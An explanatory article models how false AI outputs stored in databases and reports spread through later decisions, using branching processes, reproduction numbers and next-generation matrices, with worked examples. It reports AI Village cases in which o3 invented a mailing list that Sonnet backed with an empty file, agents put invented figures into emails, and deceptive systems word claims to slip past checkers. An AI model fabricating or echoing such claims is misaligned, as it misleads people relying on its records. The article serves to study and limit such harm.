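# How contamination from rare false outputs grows with reuse: branching-process models

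## What does it mean for a false output to contaminate later decisions?

AI systems write to notes, databases and reports that people and other AI systems use in their work. A false statement stored there can outlast the task that produced it. Someone relies on it and may repeat it elsewhere, where the next reader finds it. How many decisions it distorts therefore depends heavily on what happens after the system writes it. Branching processes, probability models that epidemiologists also use for the early stage of an outbreak, give a way to calculate that number.

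Suppose a manufacturer has an AI agent (a language model that can use tools and carry out multi-step tasks) keep a shared database of suppliers. The agent misreads a scanned certificate and records that one supplier's safety certification runs until 2028, when it actually lapsed last spring. A week later, a second agent drafting the quarterly purchasing report looks up the supplier and lists it as certified. The head of purchasing reads the report and renews the supplier's contract.

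The first agent's untrue statement is a *false output*. The database entry is a *false record*, a stored item that contains the false claim and that others can read later. It is also a *seed*, because nobody copied it from an earlier false record. A *consumer* is any person, agent or program that reads a record in order to decide or write something, so the second agent and the head of purchasing are both consumers. Each relied on the claim, which is called *adoption*, and so made a *contaminated decision*. This term covers outputs as well as choices, so it applies to both the report and the renewal. The report also became a new false record when it went into a folder where colleagues and other agents will consult it. Turning a decision into a record in this way is called *write-back*. The head of purchasing signed the renewal but wrote nothing that anyone else will read, so that branch of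 the chain stopped there.

A real chain of this kind occurred in AI Village, a project in which models from several companies work together on open-ended goals. According to AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event*, the agents were planning a public gathering when o3, an OpenAI model, invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one with the number 93 in its title, which was enough to support the claim. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the list. In *Why we need a machine sociology #4*, Carrigan quotes the project's team as saying that this wasted more than eight hours and blaming "sycophantic agreement" among the agents. This is a single anecdote that doesn't record how often an agent read the claim and rejected it, so it can't be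 used to estimate how likely an agent is to adopt a false claim.

Consumers adopt such claims partly because of how agents keep their memory. Within one working session, an agent can often find the mistake in its action log. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how, after enough rounds of summarising, only the conclusion survives, and the next agent inherits it as given. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds that early errors stored as assumptions can later reappear as apparent corroboration. In the supplier case, a careful reader who compares the purchasing report with the database will find that they agree, and may not notice that the second agent took one from the other.

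### Branching processes

A branching process describes a population that reproduces at random. Each item produces some number of successors, possibly none. The probability of each number is the same for every item and doesn't depend on how many successors other items have. If the k members of generation n have Y₁, Y₂, …, Yₖ successors, then generation n + 1 has Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Yₖ members. Jacob (2010), in *Branching Processes*, treats this as the simplest model of the start of an epidemic.

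In a branching model of contamination, the items are false records, and a record's successors are the new false records that consumers write after relying on it. All the worked numbers that follow come from an invented system that produces and stores 1,000,000 outputs a day. One in 10,000 is false, so the system adds 100 false records, or seeds, each day. Consumers consult each record 0.5 times a day (the *reuse rate*, λ). A false record stays available and uncorrected for 20 days on average (the *retention time*, T). A consumer who reads the false claim relies on it with probability 0.4 (the *adoption probability*, q), and one contaminated decision in five becomes a new record that others can read (the *write-back fraction*, w). On average, a false record is therefore read 10 times, which leads to 4 contaminated decisions and 0.8 new false records. This last figure is the *reproduction number*,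 R = λTqw.

False records leave an average of 0.8 successors, but the number can vary widely from one record to another. If readings come at random moments and every record lasts exactly 20 days, the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution. About 45 per cent of false records leave no successor, 36 per cent leave one, 14 per cent leave two and 5 per cent leave three or more.

The mathematics comes from a question about surnames. Victorian writers had noticed that the names of prominent families kept disappearing, and some concluded that comfort and intellect reduce fertility. In his preface to Watson and Galton's *On the Probability of the Extinction of Families*, the statistician Francis Galton objected that chance alone must end many family lines, so nobody could infer anything about fertility before working out how many. He tried to work this out by hand, starting with 10,000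 persons, but gave up and put the problem to the readers of the *Educational Times*. He asked them to suppose that every man in a colony has a different surname, and that fixed percentages of the men have no adult sons, one, two, and so on up to five, and to find what proportion of the surnames has disappeared after r generations.

The first answer was wrong, and Galton asked his friend Henry William Watson, a clergyman, to work on the problem. Watson assumed that the percentages stay the same from one generation to the next and that generations do not overlap, though he and Galton conceded that neither assumption was strictly correct. For false records, overlap between generations matters little if only the total is of interest, since a copy counts once whenever a consumer writes it. Watson wrongly concluded that all surnames tend to disappear. A line is sure to die out only if the average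 number of sons is one or less (and not every man has exactly one), and the same threshold applies to contamination. The French statistician Bienaymé had reached the correct answer in 1845, which is why many authors put his name first.

Galton's objection also applies to records. When the same false claim turns up in thirty documents, it may be an ordinary claim whose first few copies happened to be read, though an investigator may suppose that it was unusually persuasive or that the checks had failed. Most false claims leave short chains of copies or none, and nobody investigates those.

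### From infections to records

Epidemiologists adopted the method in the 1950s. Barbour (2007), in *Coupling a branching process to an infinite dimensional epidemic process*, credits Whittle, Kendall and Bartlett, who treated the people a patient infects as the patient's "offspring". The approximation suits the beginning of an outbreak because, with few cases, whether the disease establishes itself depends on chance, which equations for averages leave out. Nearly everyone a patient meets is also still susceptible, so one patient's infections hardly reduce the number another can cause. *Stochastic epidemics in a homogeneous community* (2018) cites the early spread of Ebola in West Africa in 2014 as a case where modellers used such an approximation.

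The reproduction number has a similar history. Demographers first used it to count offspring, and epidemiologists then used it to count infective cases, as Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019) recount in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)*. *Simulation applications to support teaching and research in epidemiological dynamics* gives its simplest form as the contact rate times the chance of transmission per contact times the infectious period. Each of these three factors has a counterpart among records.

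| Epidemic | Records and decisions | Invented system |
|---|---|---|
| Infected person | False record | |
| First case, from outside | Seed | 100 a day |
| Contact | A consumer reads the record | λ = 0.5 a day |
| Infection at a contact | The consumer relies on the claim and writes it into a new record | qw = 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 |
| Infectious period | Retention time | T = 20 days |
| Recovery | Correction, deletion or expiry of the record | after 20 days on average |
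| New cases per case | New false records per false record | R = 0.8 |

R is measured in new cases per existing case. As Delamater and colleagues stress for diseases, it does not measure speed or severity. R can be 0.8 whether the copies appear within an hour or over a month, and whether the false claim concerns a safety certificate or the spelling of a street name.

Recent studies of AI agents use different units of infection. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) use an agent's working session. A session that goes wrong by itself is the seed, and contagion requires both that a message reaches another agent and that this agent acts on it. They study unsafe strategies rather than false claims, but the distinction between exposure and adoption is the same. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) counts the secondary hallucinated contributions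 that one propagated claim generates, which is closer to counting records. The record is the better unit when false claims spread mainly through storage, because a note stays readable long after the agent that wrote it has stopped running.

The analogy between a false claim and an infection is loose in several places, some of which affect the mathematics. In *The power of a good idea*, Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues fitted epidemic models to the spread of Feynman diagrams, a method of calculation, among physicists after the Second World War. They warned that passing on an idea is usually a conscious act, that people have reasons to seek ideas out, and that no immune system clears an idea from someone who holds it. The second agent in the supplier case, for example, found the database entry because it was looking for one. Contact rates for records therefore depend on what consumers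 need to know, and a false entry on a much-wanted fact will have more readers than we would expect from the average λ.

Correcting a record also does not always give it lasting immunity to the same error. Someone may correct the supplier's entry but not the purchasing report, and the next agent that updates the database from the report then puts the false date back. The simple branching process suits this case rather well, because Jacob shows that a disease from which people recover at once and without immunity reduces to exactly that process. Lasting immunity is harder to model because it uses up the susceptible population, so later cases cause fewer new cases than earlier ones did. The simple process leaves out this slowdown, a limitation that *Heterogeneity matters* also lists.

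False records stop spreading more as infections do than as rumours do. In the rumour model that Daley and Kendall published in the 1960s, which Ducasse (2026) extends to networks in *Propagation of opinions on a network*, people stop passing a rumour on when they meet others who already know it. Hardly anyone knows it at the start, so almost nothing stops the first spreaders, and the rumour always takes hold in part of the population, without having to pass a threshold. If false records stopped circulating only once their content had become familiar, they would have no threshold either, and R would be of little use. But a database entry goes out of date, or someone deletes or corrects it, whether or not its readers have seen the claim before. Familiarity can still play a small part, because a consumer may decline to write down what is already on file.

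### Decisions that end a chain and records that continue it

Of the 4 contaminated decisions that follow directly from one false record in the invented system, an average of 3.2 end their branch of the chain and 0.8 continue it by producing a new record that can mislead further readers. Both kinds can do damage, but only the second kind counts toward the reproduction number. Counting all 4 as successors would give a reproduction number of 4 instead of 0.8, and would predict explosive growth in a system where every chain dies out.

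The opposite mistake is to judge the damage from the reproduction number R alone. If 1,000 employees each read a wrong figure on a dashboard once and nobody copies it, its R is zero. With the same adoption probability, it still contaminates 400 decisions, a hundred times as many as one false record contaminates directly in the invented system.

Whether a decision ends the chain depends on what the organisation stores, not on the decision's importance. If the head of purchasing had entered the renewal in a contract register with the remark "certified to 2028", that entry would have been another false record. Agents that log and summarise each step of their work may therefore have a much higher write-back fraction than managers who only sign a form.

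### Why an error rate does not give the total

Developers usually report accuracy per output, and the invented system would have an excellent figure of 99.99 per cent. In a second system with the same volume and error rate, where one consumer reads each output and then discards it, the 100 false outputs a day would contaminate 40 decisions. In the first system, a day's 100 seeds contaminate 400 decisions through direct reading alone, and the next section adds those that follow from copies. To reduce even the direct figure to 40, the developer would have to cut the error rate to one in 100,000. Wu and colleagues make the corresponding point about agents, that how often seeds arise does not determine how many others a seed can affect.

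Even the full count of contaminated decisions doesn't measure harm, because it gives a contract for paper clips the same weight as a contract for brake parts. Estimating harm requires either multiplying the count by the average harm per decision or counting the serious decisions separately.

None of the parameters λ, T, q and w represents why the original statement was false. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes another AI Village exercise, in which agents put invented engagement numbers into outreach emails. The visible reasoning behind one such number mentioned only growth metrics "to demonstrate relevance", so it is unclear whether the agent was lying or filling a gap with something plausible. A recipient who believes the number makes the same contaminated decision in either case, so the model applies to both honest mistakes and deception. Intent can still change the parameters'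 values. A deceptive system might place a claim where many consumers will read it, or word it so that checkers miss it, which would raise λ, q or T.

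## How many decisions does one false output contaminate on average?

A false output contaminates the decisions of consumers who read it and, through its copies, the decisions of people and agents who never saw it. We find the average total by counting the effects of a single false record while it is available, then adding up the effects of all the records in its chain.

### One false record

In the invented system, consumers read a false record λT = 10 times on average. This average doesn't depend on how retention times vary around their mean. If half of all false records vanished at once and the rest lasted 40 days, the average would still be 10. Ball, Britton and Neal (2014) note in *On expected durations of birth-death processes* that the same holds for the reproduction number and the average size of a whole chain, if each individual reproduces at a constant rate while it lives.

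The average number of decisions that one false record contaminates directly is

m = λTq

or 10 × 0.4 = 4 in the invented system. The count is of decisions and not of people, so a buyer who relies on the same wrong entry for two contracts adds two.

Multiplying by the write-back fraction gives the reproduction number,

R = wm = λTqw,

or 0.2 × 4 = 0.8.

### The whole chain

Call the seed generation 0, its copies generation 1, the copies of those copies generation 2, and so on. The seed leaves R copies on average. Each of them also leaves R copies on average, so generation 2 has R² members and generation g has R^g. Miller (2018), in *A primer on the use of probability generating functions*, proves this for infections that start from a single case. The average number of false records in the chain, including the seed, is then

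S = 1 + R + R² + R³ + …

Multiplying S by R gives the same series without its first term, so S − RS = 1 and S = 1/(1 − R). With R = 0.8, the chain contains 5 false records on average, the seed and 4 copies.

Each of these records directly contaminates m decisions, which gives the average total for one seed:

D = m/(1 − R) = 4/0.2 = 20 contaminated decisions.

A quicker derivation gives the same result. The seed contaminates m decisions directly, and each of its R copies leads to another D on average. Hence D = m + RD, which holds here because 20 = 4 + 0.8 × 20. The total also agrees with the write-back fraction, since one in five of the 20 decisions becomes a record, which accounts for the 4 copies. The other 16 decisions create no new records.

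All of this holds only for R below 1. At R = 1 or above, the terms of the series don't shrink, so the sum is infinite and the formula fails. At R = 1.5, for example, it gives a chain of minus 2 records.

Few chains look like the average one. If the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution, Miller's results give the probability that a chain contains exactly j records as

e^(−jR) (jR)^(j−1) / j!

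With R = 0.8, 45 per cent of chains stop at the seed, 16 per cent contain two records and 9 per cent contain three. Only about 21 per cent contain more than the average of five records, but these chains hold 71 per cent of all false records. Someone who traces only a few false outputs will probably see mostly short chains and underestimate the average.

### From one seed to a daily total

Suppose a system produces and stores N outputs a day, of which a share p are false. It adds Np seeds a day, and each leads to D contaminated decisions on average. In the long run the daily total is

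Np × m/(1 − R) = Np × λTq/(1 − λTqw).

For the invented system, this gives 100 × 20 = 2,000 contaminated decisions a day, or one for every 500 outputs, although only one output in 10,000 is false. If the system stored only a tenth of its outputs, and these were as accurate as the rest, N would be 100,000 and the total would be 200 a day.

Today's contaminated decisions come partly from today's seeds and partly from records that consumers copied from seeds weeks or months ago. When seeds arrive at a steady rate, the contributions of all past days to today add up to the same number as the contributions of today's seeds to all future days, so a sum over a chain's whole life also gives the daily figure.

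Every chain still ends, and only new seeds keep the total up. Some animal diseases behave this way in humans. *Inference of R 0 and Transmission Heterogeneity* describes "stuttering chains" of monkeypox and Nipah virus, which start when an infection arrives from outside and always die out because R is below 1. Mathematicians call these arrivals immigrants, a term that *Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Population Systems* (2017) uses.

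The formula for the daily total rests on several assumptions:

- Consumers treat each record independently. How often they read it, and whether they believe it, doesn't depend on how many other records contain the same claim.
- N, p, λ, T, q and w stay constant over time.
- Copies are as readable as originals. Consumers find them as often, believe them as readily and copy them as frequently, and they stay available for as long.
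- Contamination doesn't use up the decisions that are still open to it.

Because the parameter values are only illustrative, the figure of 2,000 a day is not an estimate for any real system.

### Halving the error rate or the retention time

Suppose the developer can either halve the share of false outputs or halve how long false records stay available. With half as many false outputs, the system adds 50 seeds a day. Each still leads to 20 contaminated decisions, so the total falls from 2,000 to 1,000.

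With half the retention time, the system still adds 100 seeds a day, but consumers read each false record 5 times instead of 10, so m falls to 2 and R to 0.4. The average chain shrinks from 5 false records to 1/0.6, or about 1.67, and one seed leads to 2 × 1.67, or about 3.33, contaminated decisions. The total falls to about 333 a day, a sixth of what it was. To get the same result by improving accuracy alone, the developer would have to cut the error rate from one in 10,000 to one in 60,000.

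The contaminated decisions per day in each generation show where the difference comes from:

| Records that consumers relied on | Original system | Error rate halved | Retention time halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds (generation 0) | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Copies of seeds (generation 1) | 320 | 160 | 80 |
| Generation 2 | 256 | 128 | 32 |
| Generation 3 | 205 | 102 | 13 |
| Generation 4 | 164 | 82 | 5 |
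| Generation 5 and later | 655 | 328 | 3 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,000 | 333 |

Halving the error rate halves every row. Halving the retention time reduces the total more, because it halves both the direct decisions and the number of copies each record leaves, and the second reduction compounds with each generation. Direct decisions fall from 400 to 200, decisions from copies of seeds fall to a quarter, those from generation 2 to an eighth, and those from generation 3 to a sixteenth. The total falls to a sixth, with a factor of two from the direct effect and a factor of three from the shorter chains.

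Wu and colleagues also conclude that, for AI agents, preventing some spontaneous failures leaves each remaining chain as long as before, whereas correcting or containing failures earlier shortens it. This follows from the structure of their model. They didn't measure how often sessions make contact or how quickly they recover, so we can't tell from their argument how large either effect would be among real agents.

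### How much comes from copies

In the original system, people and agents who read a seed make 400 of the 2,000 contaminated decisions a day, or 20 per cent. Copies account for the other 80 per cent. The share from copies always equals R, because direct readers make m of the m/(1 − R) contaminated decisions, a share of 1 − R. Halving the retention time reduces the share from copies to 40 per cent.

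Most of the contaminated decisions that come from copying come from copies of copies. In the original system, direct copies of seeds account for 16 per cent of all contaminated decisions, and later generations account for 64 per cent. An auditor who found every false output and interviewed everyone who had read it would therefore discover one contaminated decision in five. Interviewing the readers of each direct copy as well would raise the figure to 36 per cent. To pass 90 per cent, the auditor would have to trace copies through the tenth generation, by which time the wording may have changed several times and nobody may remember where the claim came from.

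Later generations matter much less when R is small. With R = 0.4, an audit that covered the seeds and their direct copies would find 84 per cent of the contaminated decisions.

### How long the steady state takes to form

A new system has no old false records, so it starts well below its long-run total. The US Department of Energy (DOE) teaches reactor operators the same calculation for a shut-down reactor, where each neutron causes on average fewer than one new neutron but a source keeps adding more. DOE's *Subcritical Multiplication Factor* gives an example in which this average, the counterpart of R, is 0.6 and the source adds 100 neutrons per generation. The number of neutrons rises from 100 in the first generation to 160, 196 and 218 in the next three, and levels off at 250 by the tenth. If the invented system added 100 seeds per generation with R = 0.8, it would have 100, 180, 244 and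 295 false records in the first four generations and 446 by the tenth, still short of the eventual 500.

The closer R is to 1, the higher the final level and the longer it takes to reach. In DOE's *Effect Of Reactivity Changes On Subcritical Multiplication*, a reactor with a source of 1,000 neutrons a second settles at 2,500 neutrons a second when the multiplication factor is 0.6 and at 71,400 when it is 0.986.

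Converting generations into days requires an assumption about when records disappear. The simplest is that each false record has the same chance of removal every day, whatever its age. With a mean retention time of 20 days, the system loses 5 per cent of its available false records a day, while consumers write new copies equal to 4 per cent of them (λqw = 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04). The net loss is 1 per cent a day, so 100 new seeds a day keep the number of available false records steady at 10,000. Each record contaminates λq = 0.2 decisions a day, which again gives a total of 2,000 contaminated decisions a day.

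The gap between the current number and 10,000 closes by about 1 per cent a day. Starting from an empty store, the system produces about 520 contaminated decisions a day after 30 days, 1,260 after 100 days and 1,800 after 230 days. A one-month pilot would end with roughly a quarter of the eventual daily number, even though the parameters would not change afterwards. Halving the retention time makes the net loss 6 per cent a day, and the system then reaches 90 per cent of its long-run total in 38 days.

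Unlike the long-run total, these times depend on how retention times vary. If every record lasted exactly 20 days, consumers would write copies when the parent was 10 days old on average, and the original system would take about 110 days instead of 230 to reach 1,800 decisions a day.

Either way, the total takes much longer to build up than a typical chain lasts. Ball and colleagues show that a chain lasts −ln(1 − R)/R mean lifetimes on average, or about 40 days when R is 0.8 and T is 20 days. The total takes longer because a minority of long chains accounts for most of the contaminated decisions, and many of those decisions come months after the seed.

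The same delay applies when the errors stop. Suppose the original system has reached its steady state, and its developer then fixes the model so that it produces no more false outputs, but leaves the stored records alone. If the chance of removal is the same every day, the daily number of contaminated decisions falls by only 1 per cent a day. After 100 days it is still more than 700, and by the time the last chain dies out, the old records have contaminated about 200,000 further decisions.

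## When does contamination grow instead of dying out?

If false records in the invented system lasted 25 days on average instead of 20, R would be 1. If they lasted 50 days, R would be 2. A system is *subcritical* when R is below 1 and *supercritical* when R is above 1, and it can move from one to the other without producing any extra false outputs.

### Copying against removal

With the same chance of removal every day, the original system gains 4 per cent in copies and loses 5 per cent of its false records a day. Longer retention leaves the gain as it is but lowers the loss, to 4 per cent when T is 25 days and 2 per cent when T is 50 days. Without new seeds, the number of false records would then stay level on average or grow by 2 per cent a day, instead of shrinking. The general growth rate is

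r = λqw − 1/T = (R − 1)/T,

which is positive exactly when R is above 1. At r = 0.02 a day, the number doubles every ln 2/0.02, or about 35 days.

Adding the 100 daily seeds and starting from an empty store gives these numbers of contaminated decisions a day:

| Days since the start | T = 20, R = 0.8 | T = 25, R = 1 | T = 50, R = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 520 | 600 | 820 |
| 100 | 1,260 | 2,000 | 6,390 |
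| 365 | 1,950 | 7,300 | 1,480,000 |
| Long run | levels off at 2,000 | rises by 20 each day | doubles every 35 days |

At R = 1, each record replaces itself on average, so the daily seeds make the total rise in a straight line. The last figure for R = 2 assumes that nothing limits growth. A real system has a finite number of decisions to contaminate, and growth would slow long before it ran out of them.

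After a month, the three systems still look rather similar. It would be hard to tell the system where contamination levels off from the one where it doubles every 35 days by counting contaminated decisions in a 30-day pilot.

The speed of growth depends on how often records are read and how long they last, as well as on R. If consumers read each record 5 times a day and records lasted 5 days, R would also be 2, but the number of false records would double every three and a half days. Whether the number grows or shrinks depends only on R. *On the definition and the computation of the basic reproduction ratio R0* (Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Metz, 1990) shows that this holds for epidemics even when infected individuals differ in age, behaviour or other respects.

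### The chance that one chain dies out

The growth rate, R, is an average over many chains. A single chain can die out even when R is 2, because someone may delete the seed before anybody relies on it. Miller calls it a common misconception that an epidemic is inevitable once R exceeds 1.

Calculating the chance of extinction requires the probability of every possible number of successors. If a false record leaves k copies with probability pₖ, the *generating function* of this distribution is

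f(x) = p₀ + p₁x + p₂x² + p₃x³ + …

Suppose that a chain started by a single record dies out with probability x. If a seed leaves k copies, each of them starts a chain of its own, and all k chains die out with probability xᵏ because they are independent. Averaging over the possible values of k gives f(x). But this is also the probability that the seed's whole chain dies out, which is x. The extinction probability must therefore satisfy

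x = f(x).

One solution is always x = 1, since the probabilities pₖ add up to 1. To find out whether this is the probability that the chain dies out, Miller follows the chain generation by generation. The probability that the seed leaves no copies is f(0) = p₀. The probability that the chain has ended by the second generation is f(p₀), by the third it is f(f(p₀)), and so on. These probabilities rise from 0 and cannot pass a solution of x = f(x), so they converge to the smallest one.

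A smaller solution than 1 exists only if R is above 1. The slope of f at x = 1 is p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + …, which is the average number of copies, R. On a graph, f starts at height p₀ and bends upwards until it meets the diagonal at x = 1. If its slope there is 1 or less, the curve lies above the diagonal all the way, so it has no earlier meeting point and extinction is certain. If the slope is greater than 1, the curve approaches that point from below the diagonal and must have crossed it earlier. (If every record leaves exactly one copy, the curve is the diagonal itself and the chain never ends.)

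When the chance of removal is the same every day, retention times follow an *exponential distribution*, and the solution is simple. The next thing to happen to a false record is either that a consumer copies it, at rate λqw, or that it disappears, at rate 1/T. It is a copy with probability R/(1 + R) and a removal with probability 1/(1 + R). To leave exactly k copies, the record must go through k copyings followed by a removal, so

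pₖ = (R/(1 + R))ᵏ × 1/(1 + R), which gives f(x) = 1/(1 + R − Rx).

Setting this equal to x and rearranging gives Rx² − (1 + R)x + 1 = 0, or (x − 1)(Rx − 1) = 0. The solutions are 1 and 1/R, and the smaller one is the probability that a chain dies out. When R exceeds 1, a chain therefore dies out with probability 1/R and grows indefinitely with probability 1 − 1/R.

With T = 50 days and R = 2, each seed therefore has a one-half chance of taking off. A third of all seeds are never copied, and these account for two thirds of the chains that die out. The surviving chains are larger than the average over all seeds, because that average includes the chains that have died out. After 100 days, one seed has produced an average of 7.4 available false records, but 46 per cent of the chains have already ended and the rest contain an average of 13.8.

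At R = 1, every chain eventually dies out, but some last a very long time. With exponential retention, one chain in 10 reaches the ninth generation and one in 101 reaches the hundredth. These rare long chains make the average chain size infinite.

The extinction probability of 1/R depends on how retention times vary. If every record lasted exactly 50 days, the number of copies would follow a Poisson distribution with mean 2. The equation x = e^(−2(1 − x)) would then give an extinction probability of about 0.20, so four seeds in five would take off instead of one in two. *Impact of the Infection Period Distribution on the Epidemic Spread* helps explain the difference by showing that a patient is more likely to infect nobody when infectious periods are exponentially distributed than when they are constant. For records with R = 2, the chance of leaving no copy is 33 per cent in the exponential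 case and 14 per cent in the constant one. Constant retention also makes the number of false records double every 22 days instead of every 35. It doesn't change the threshold for growth, and neither does uneven reuse of records, though uneven reuse can also alter the chance of takeoff.

### What rare errors do above the threshold

Contamination from several seeds can still die out, but this quickly becomes unlikely as the number of seeds grows. *Modelling the Transmission Dynamics of Tuberculosis in the Ashanti Region of Ghana* multiplies the extinction probabilities of the individual cases, since each starts an independent chain. With R = 2 and exponential retention, the chains from ten seeds all die out with probability 1 in 1,024.

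If a system adds s seeds a day, the seeds that take off arrive at an average rate of s(1 − 1/R) a day. The mean wait for the first one is

1/(s(1 − 1/R)) days.

For a system with 1,000,000 outputs a day and R = 2, this gives:

| Share of outputs that are false | Seeds a day | Mean wait for the first takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 | 100 | 29 minutes |
| One in 10 million | 0.1 | 20 days |
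| One in a billion | 0.001 | 5.5 years |

Below the threshold, making false outputs a thousand times rarer also makes contaminated decisions a thousand times rarer, permanently. Above it, the same improvement only delays contamination. While seeds are still frequent, each tenfold cut in the error rate delays any given level of contamination by about 115 days, the time it takes the number of false records to grow tenfold. Once seeds are rare, the wait for the first takeoff matters more, and each tenfold cut makes that wait ten times as long.

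That delay can still be useful. Over one year, the system with one false output in a billion has about a 17 per cent chance of at least one chain taking off. But if a thousand organisations each ran a separate copy, a chain would take off at one of them every two days on average.

Wu and colleagues use a related formula for agents. If each of M independent opportunities produces a seed with probability p, at least one seed appears with probability 1 − (1 − p)^M. Replacing p with p(1 − 1/R) gives the chance of at least one takeoff. If one output in 10 million is false and R = 2, the chance of a takeoff in a month of 30 million outputs is about 78 per cent. Wu and colleagues warn that shared prompts and common model versions can cause failures to cluster. Several months without failures would then be weaker evidence of a low error rate than the formula suggests, because one bad update could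 produce many seeds at once.

### Several kinds of record

So far, every false record has had the same prospects. In the supplier case, however, the false date stood in both a database entry and a purchasing report, and the two may differ in how often people read them and what they write afterwards. Suppose that the average number of new false records is as follows:

| New false records | From one database entry | From one report |
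|---|---|---|
| Database entries | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Reports | 0.9 | 0.5 |

This table is the *next-generation matrix*, K. Each column lists the average number of new records of each kind that one record of a given kind produces. If database entries led only to other database entries, their reproduction number would be 0.5 and every chain would die out. The same is true of reports. But a chain can keep going when database entries also lead to reports and reports lead to database entries.

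Suppose there are 40 false database entries and 60 false reports. The next generation has 40 × 0.5 + 60 × 0.4 = 44 false entries and 40 × 0.9 + 60 × 0.5 = 66 false reports. The total has risen from 100 to 110 while the proportions have stayed the same, so the generation after that will be 1.1 times as large again. An *eigenvalue* of the matrix K is a factor by which K multiplies some mix without changing its proportions, and the reproduction number is the largest eigenvalue. For this matrix, it is 0.5 + √(0.4 × 0.9) = 1.1. Whatever mix a growing chain starts with, its average composition approaches 40 per cent entries and 60 per cent reports.

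Diekmann and colleagues introduced this definition because counting the successors of one arbitrary individual can mislead. In the example, a database entry leaves 1.4 new false records and a report leaves 0.9, but neither number predicts what happens over many generations. Their paper illustrates the problem with diseases that alternate between a host and a vector, such as a mosquito. If one infected host leads to *a* infected vectors and one infected vector leads to *b* infected hosts, the number of infected hosts changes by a factor of *ab* every two generations, so the reproduction number per generation is √(*ab*). Some authors count from host to host and report *ab*. Both numbers pass 1 at the same point, but anyone comparing two systems has to know which one each analysis uses.

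They also make the two-type result easier to grasp by treating each run of copies that stays within one kind of record as a clan. A false database entry starts a clan of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 entries on average. These lead to 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 reports, each of which starts a clan of 2 reports, for a total of 3.6. Those reports lead to 3.6 × 0.4 = 1.44 new database entries, each of which starts another clan. Because each database clan leads to more than one new database clan on average, contamination grows even though every clan dies out.

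Now suppose that agents have to check the original certificate before they update the database from a report, and that this lowers the 0.4 in the table to 0.1. The largest eigenvalue falls to 0.5 + √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.8. Since the system is now subcritical, the average chain has a finite size. If the list v gives the number of seeds of each kind, the next generation is Kv, the one after it K²v, and the sum of all generations is

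v + Kv + K²v + … = (I − K)⁻¹v,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged. Adding up the kinds gives the expected cascade size 1ᵀ(I − K)⁻¹v. It is the counterpart of the earlier 1/(1 − R), and Wu and colleagues use it for chains of unsafe behaviour among different types of agent.

A false database entry now leads to a chain of 8.75 records on average, including itself, and a false report to one of 3.75. The single-type formula with R = 0.8 gives 5 for both. An organisation can therefore use the reproduction number alone to predict whether contamination will die out, but it also needs to know where seeds appear to predict how much damage they will do.

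Above the threshold, the chance of takeoff also depends on where a chain starts. *Modeling the effects of vector species composition and temperature* makes this point about dengue, which can enter a population through a person or either of two mosquito species. In the original two-type example, with Poisson numbers of successors, about 21 per cent of chains that start in the database take off, compared with 14 per cent of those that start in a report.

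The matrix K should count only new false records, not old ones that have moved to a new place. Van den Driessche and Watmough (2002), in *Reproduction numbers and sub-threshold endemic equilibria for compartmental models of disease transmission*, ensure this by calculating K as FV⁻¹. The matrix F contains the rates at which individuals in each state cause new infections, and V⁻¹ contains the average time that an infected individual spends in each state. Suppose that a false record in the invented system spends 20 days in the live database and then always moves to an archive, where consumers read it a tenth as often but it lasts for 200 days. It receives 10 readings in each place, so R is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. Measuring only the live database would give 0.8 and wrongly place the system below the threshold of 1.

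If an analyst counted the move to the archive as a new infection, K would have different entries and usually a different eigenvalue. Van den Driessche and Watmough show with a tuberculosis model that such choices change the reproduction number but not the conditions under which it equals 1. The reproduction number means "new cases per case" only if the count includes genuine new cases and nothing else.

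### The matrix for communicating agents

*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) applies the same method to a single false claim that passes between agents. Each entry of its matrix is the product of three quantities: how often one agent exposes another to the claim, how long the sender repeats it before correcting itself, and the chance that the recipient is open to the claim and adopts it. The largest eigenvalue again marks the threshold.

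Their analysis shows that adding communication links doesn't always raise R. In a network where every agent has k links, R is proportional to k if agents send as many messages over each new link as over each old one. If each agent instead divides a fixed number of messages among its recipients, R stays the same. A company that connects its agents to more colleagues should therefore check whether the agents will also send more messages.

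Niu and colleagues then simulated networks of 32 agents with invented parameters and counted an outbreak whenever at least 7 agents adopted the claim. Outbreaks occurred in 4.6 per cent of runs with R = 0.64 and 19.6 per cent with R = 1.20. The threshold is sharp only for chains that can grow without limit. In a group of 32, a subcritical chain can reach 7 agents by chance, and a small change in R near 1 changes the odds only slightly.

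### Pipelines without loops

In some systems, false records can only move forwards. One agent extracts data from certificates, another compiles supplier profiles, a third writes regional reports, and so on until the last document reaches a manager. If each false record leaves an average of 2 at the next stage, and there are five further stages after the seed, the expected total is

1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 false records.

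The chain must then stop, because there is no later stage to write to. If consumers read every record as often as in the invented system with T = 50 days, each false record contaminates 10 decisions, so one seed leads to an average of 630 contaminated decisions. With ten further stages instead of five, there would be 2,047 false records. These totals may be unacceptable, but they are finite, and with a steady supply of seeds the daily number of contaminated decisions eventually levels off.

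In this pipeline, the expected total rises gradually as the average number of copies per record passes one. Over five further stages, it is 3.7 records with 0.8 copies per record, 6 with 1, and 7.7 with 1.1. Each record leads only to kinds of record further down the line, so there are no successors after five steps and all eigenvalues of the matrix K are zero. The reproduction number of zero correctly indicates that contamination cannot grow without limit, but it does not measure the size of the total.

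The same difficulty arises when only part of a system contains loops. Diekmann and colleagues note that R above 1 guarantees growth from any starting point only if the matrix is *irreducible*, meaning every kind of record can lead to every other kind through some sequence of copies. A false note in a folder that nobody copies from will not spread, even if R is above 1 in the database next to it.

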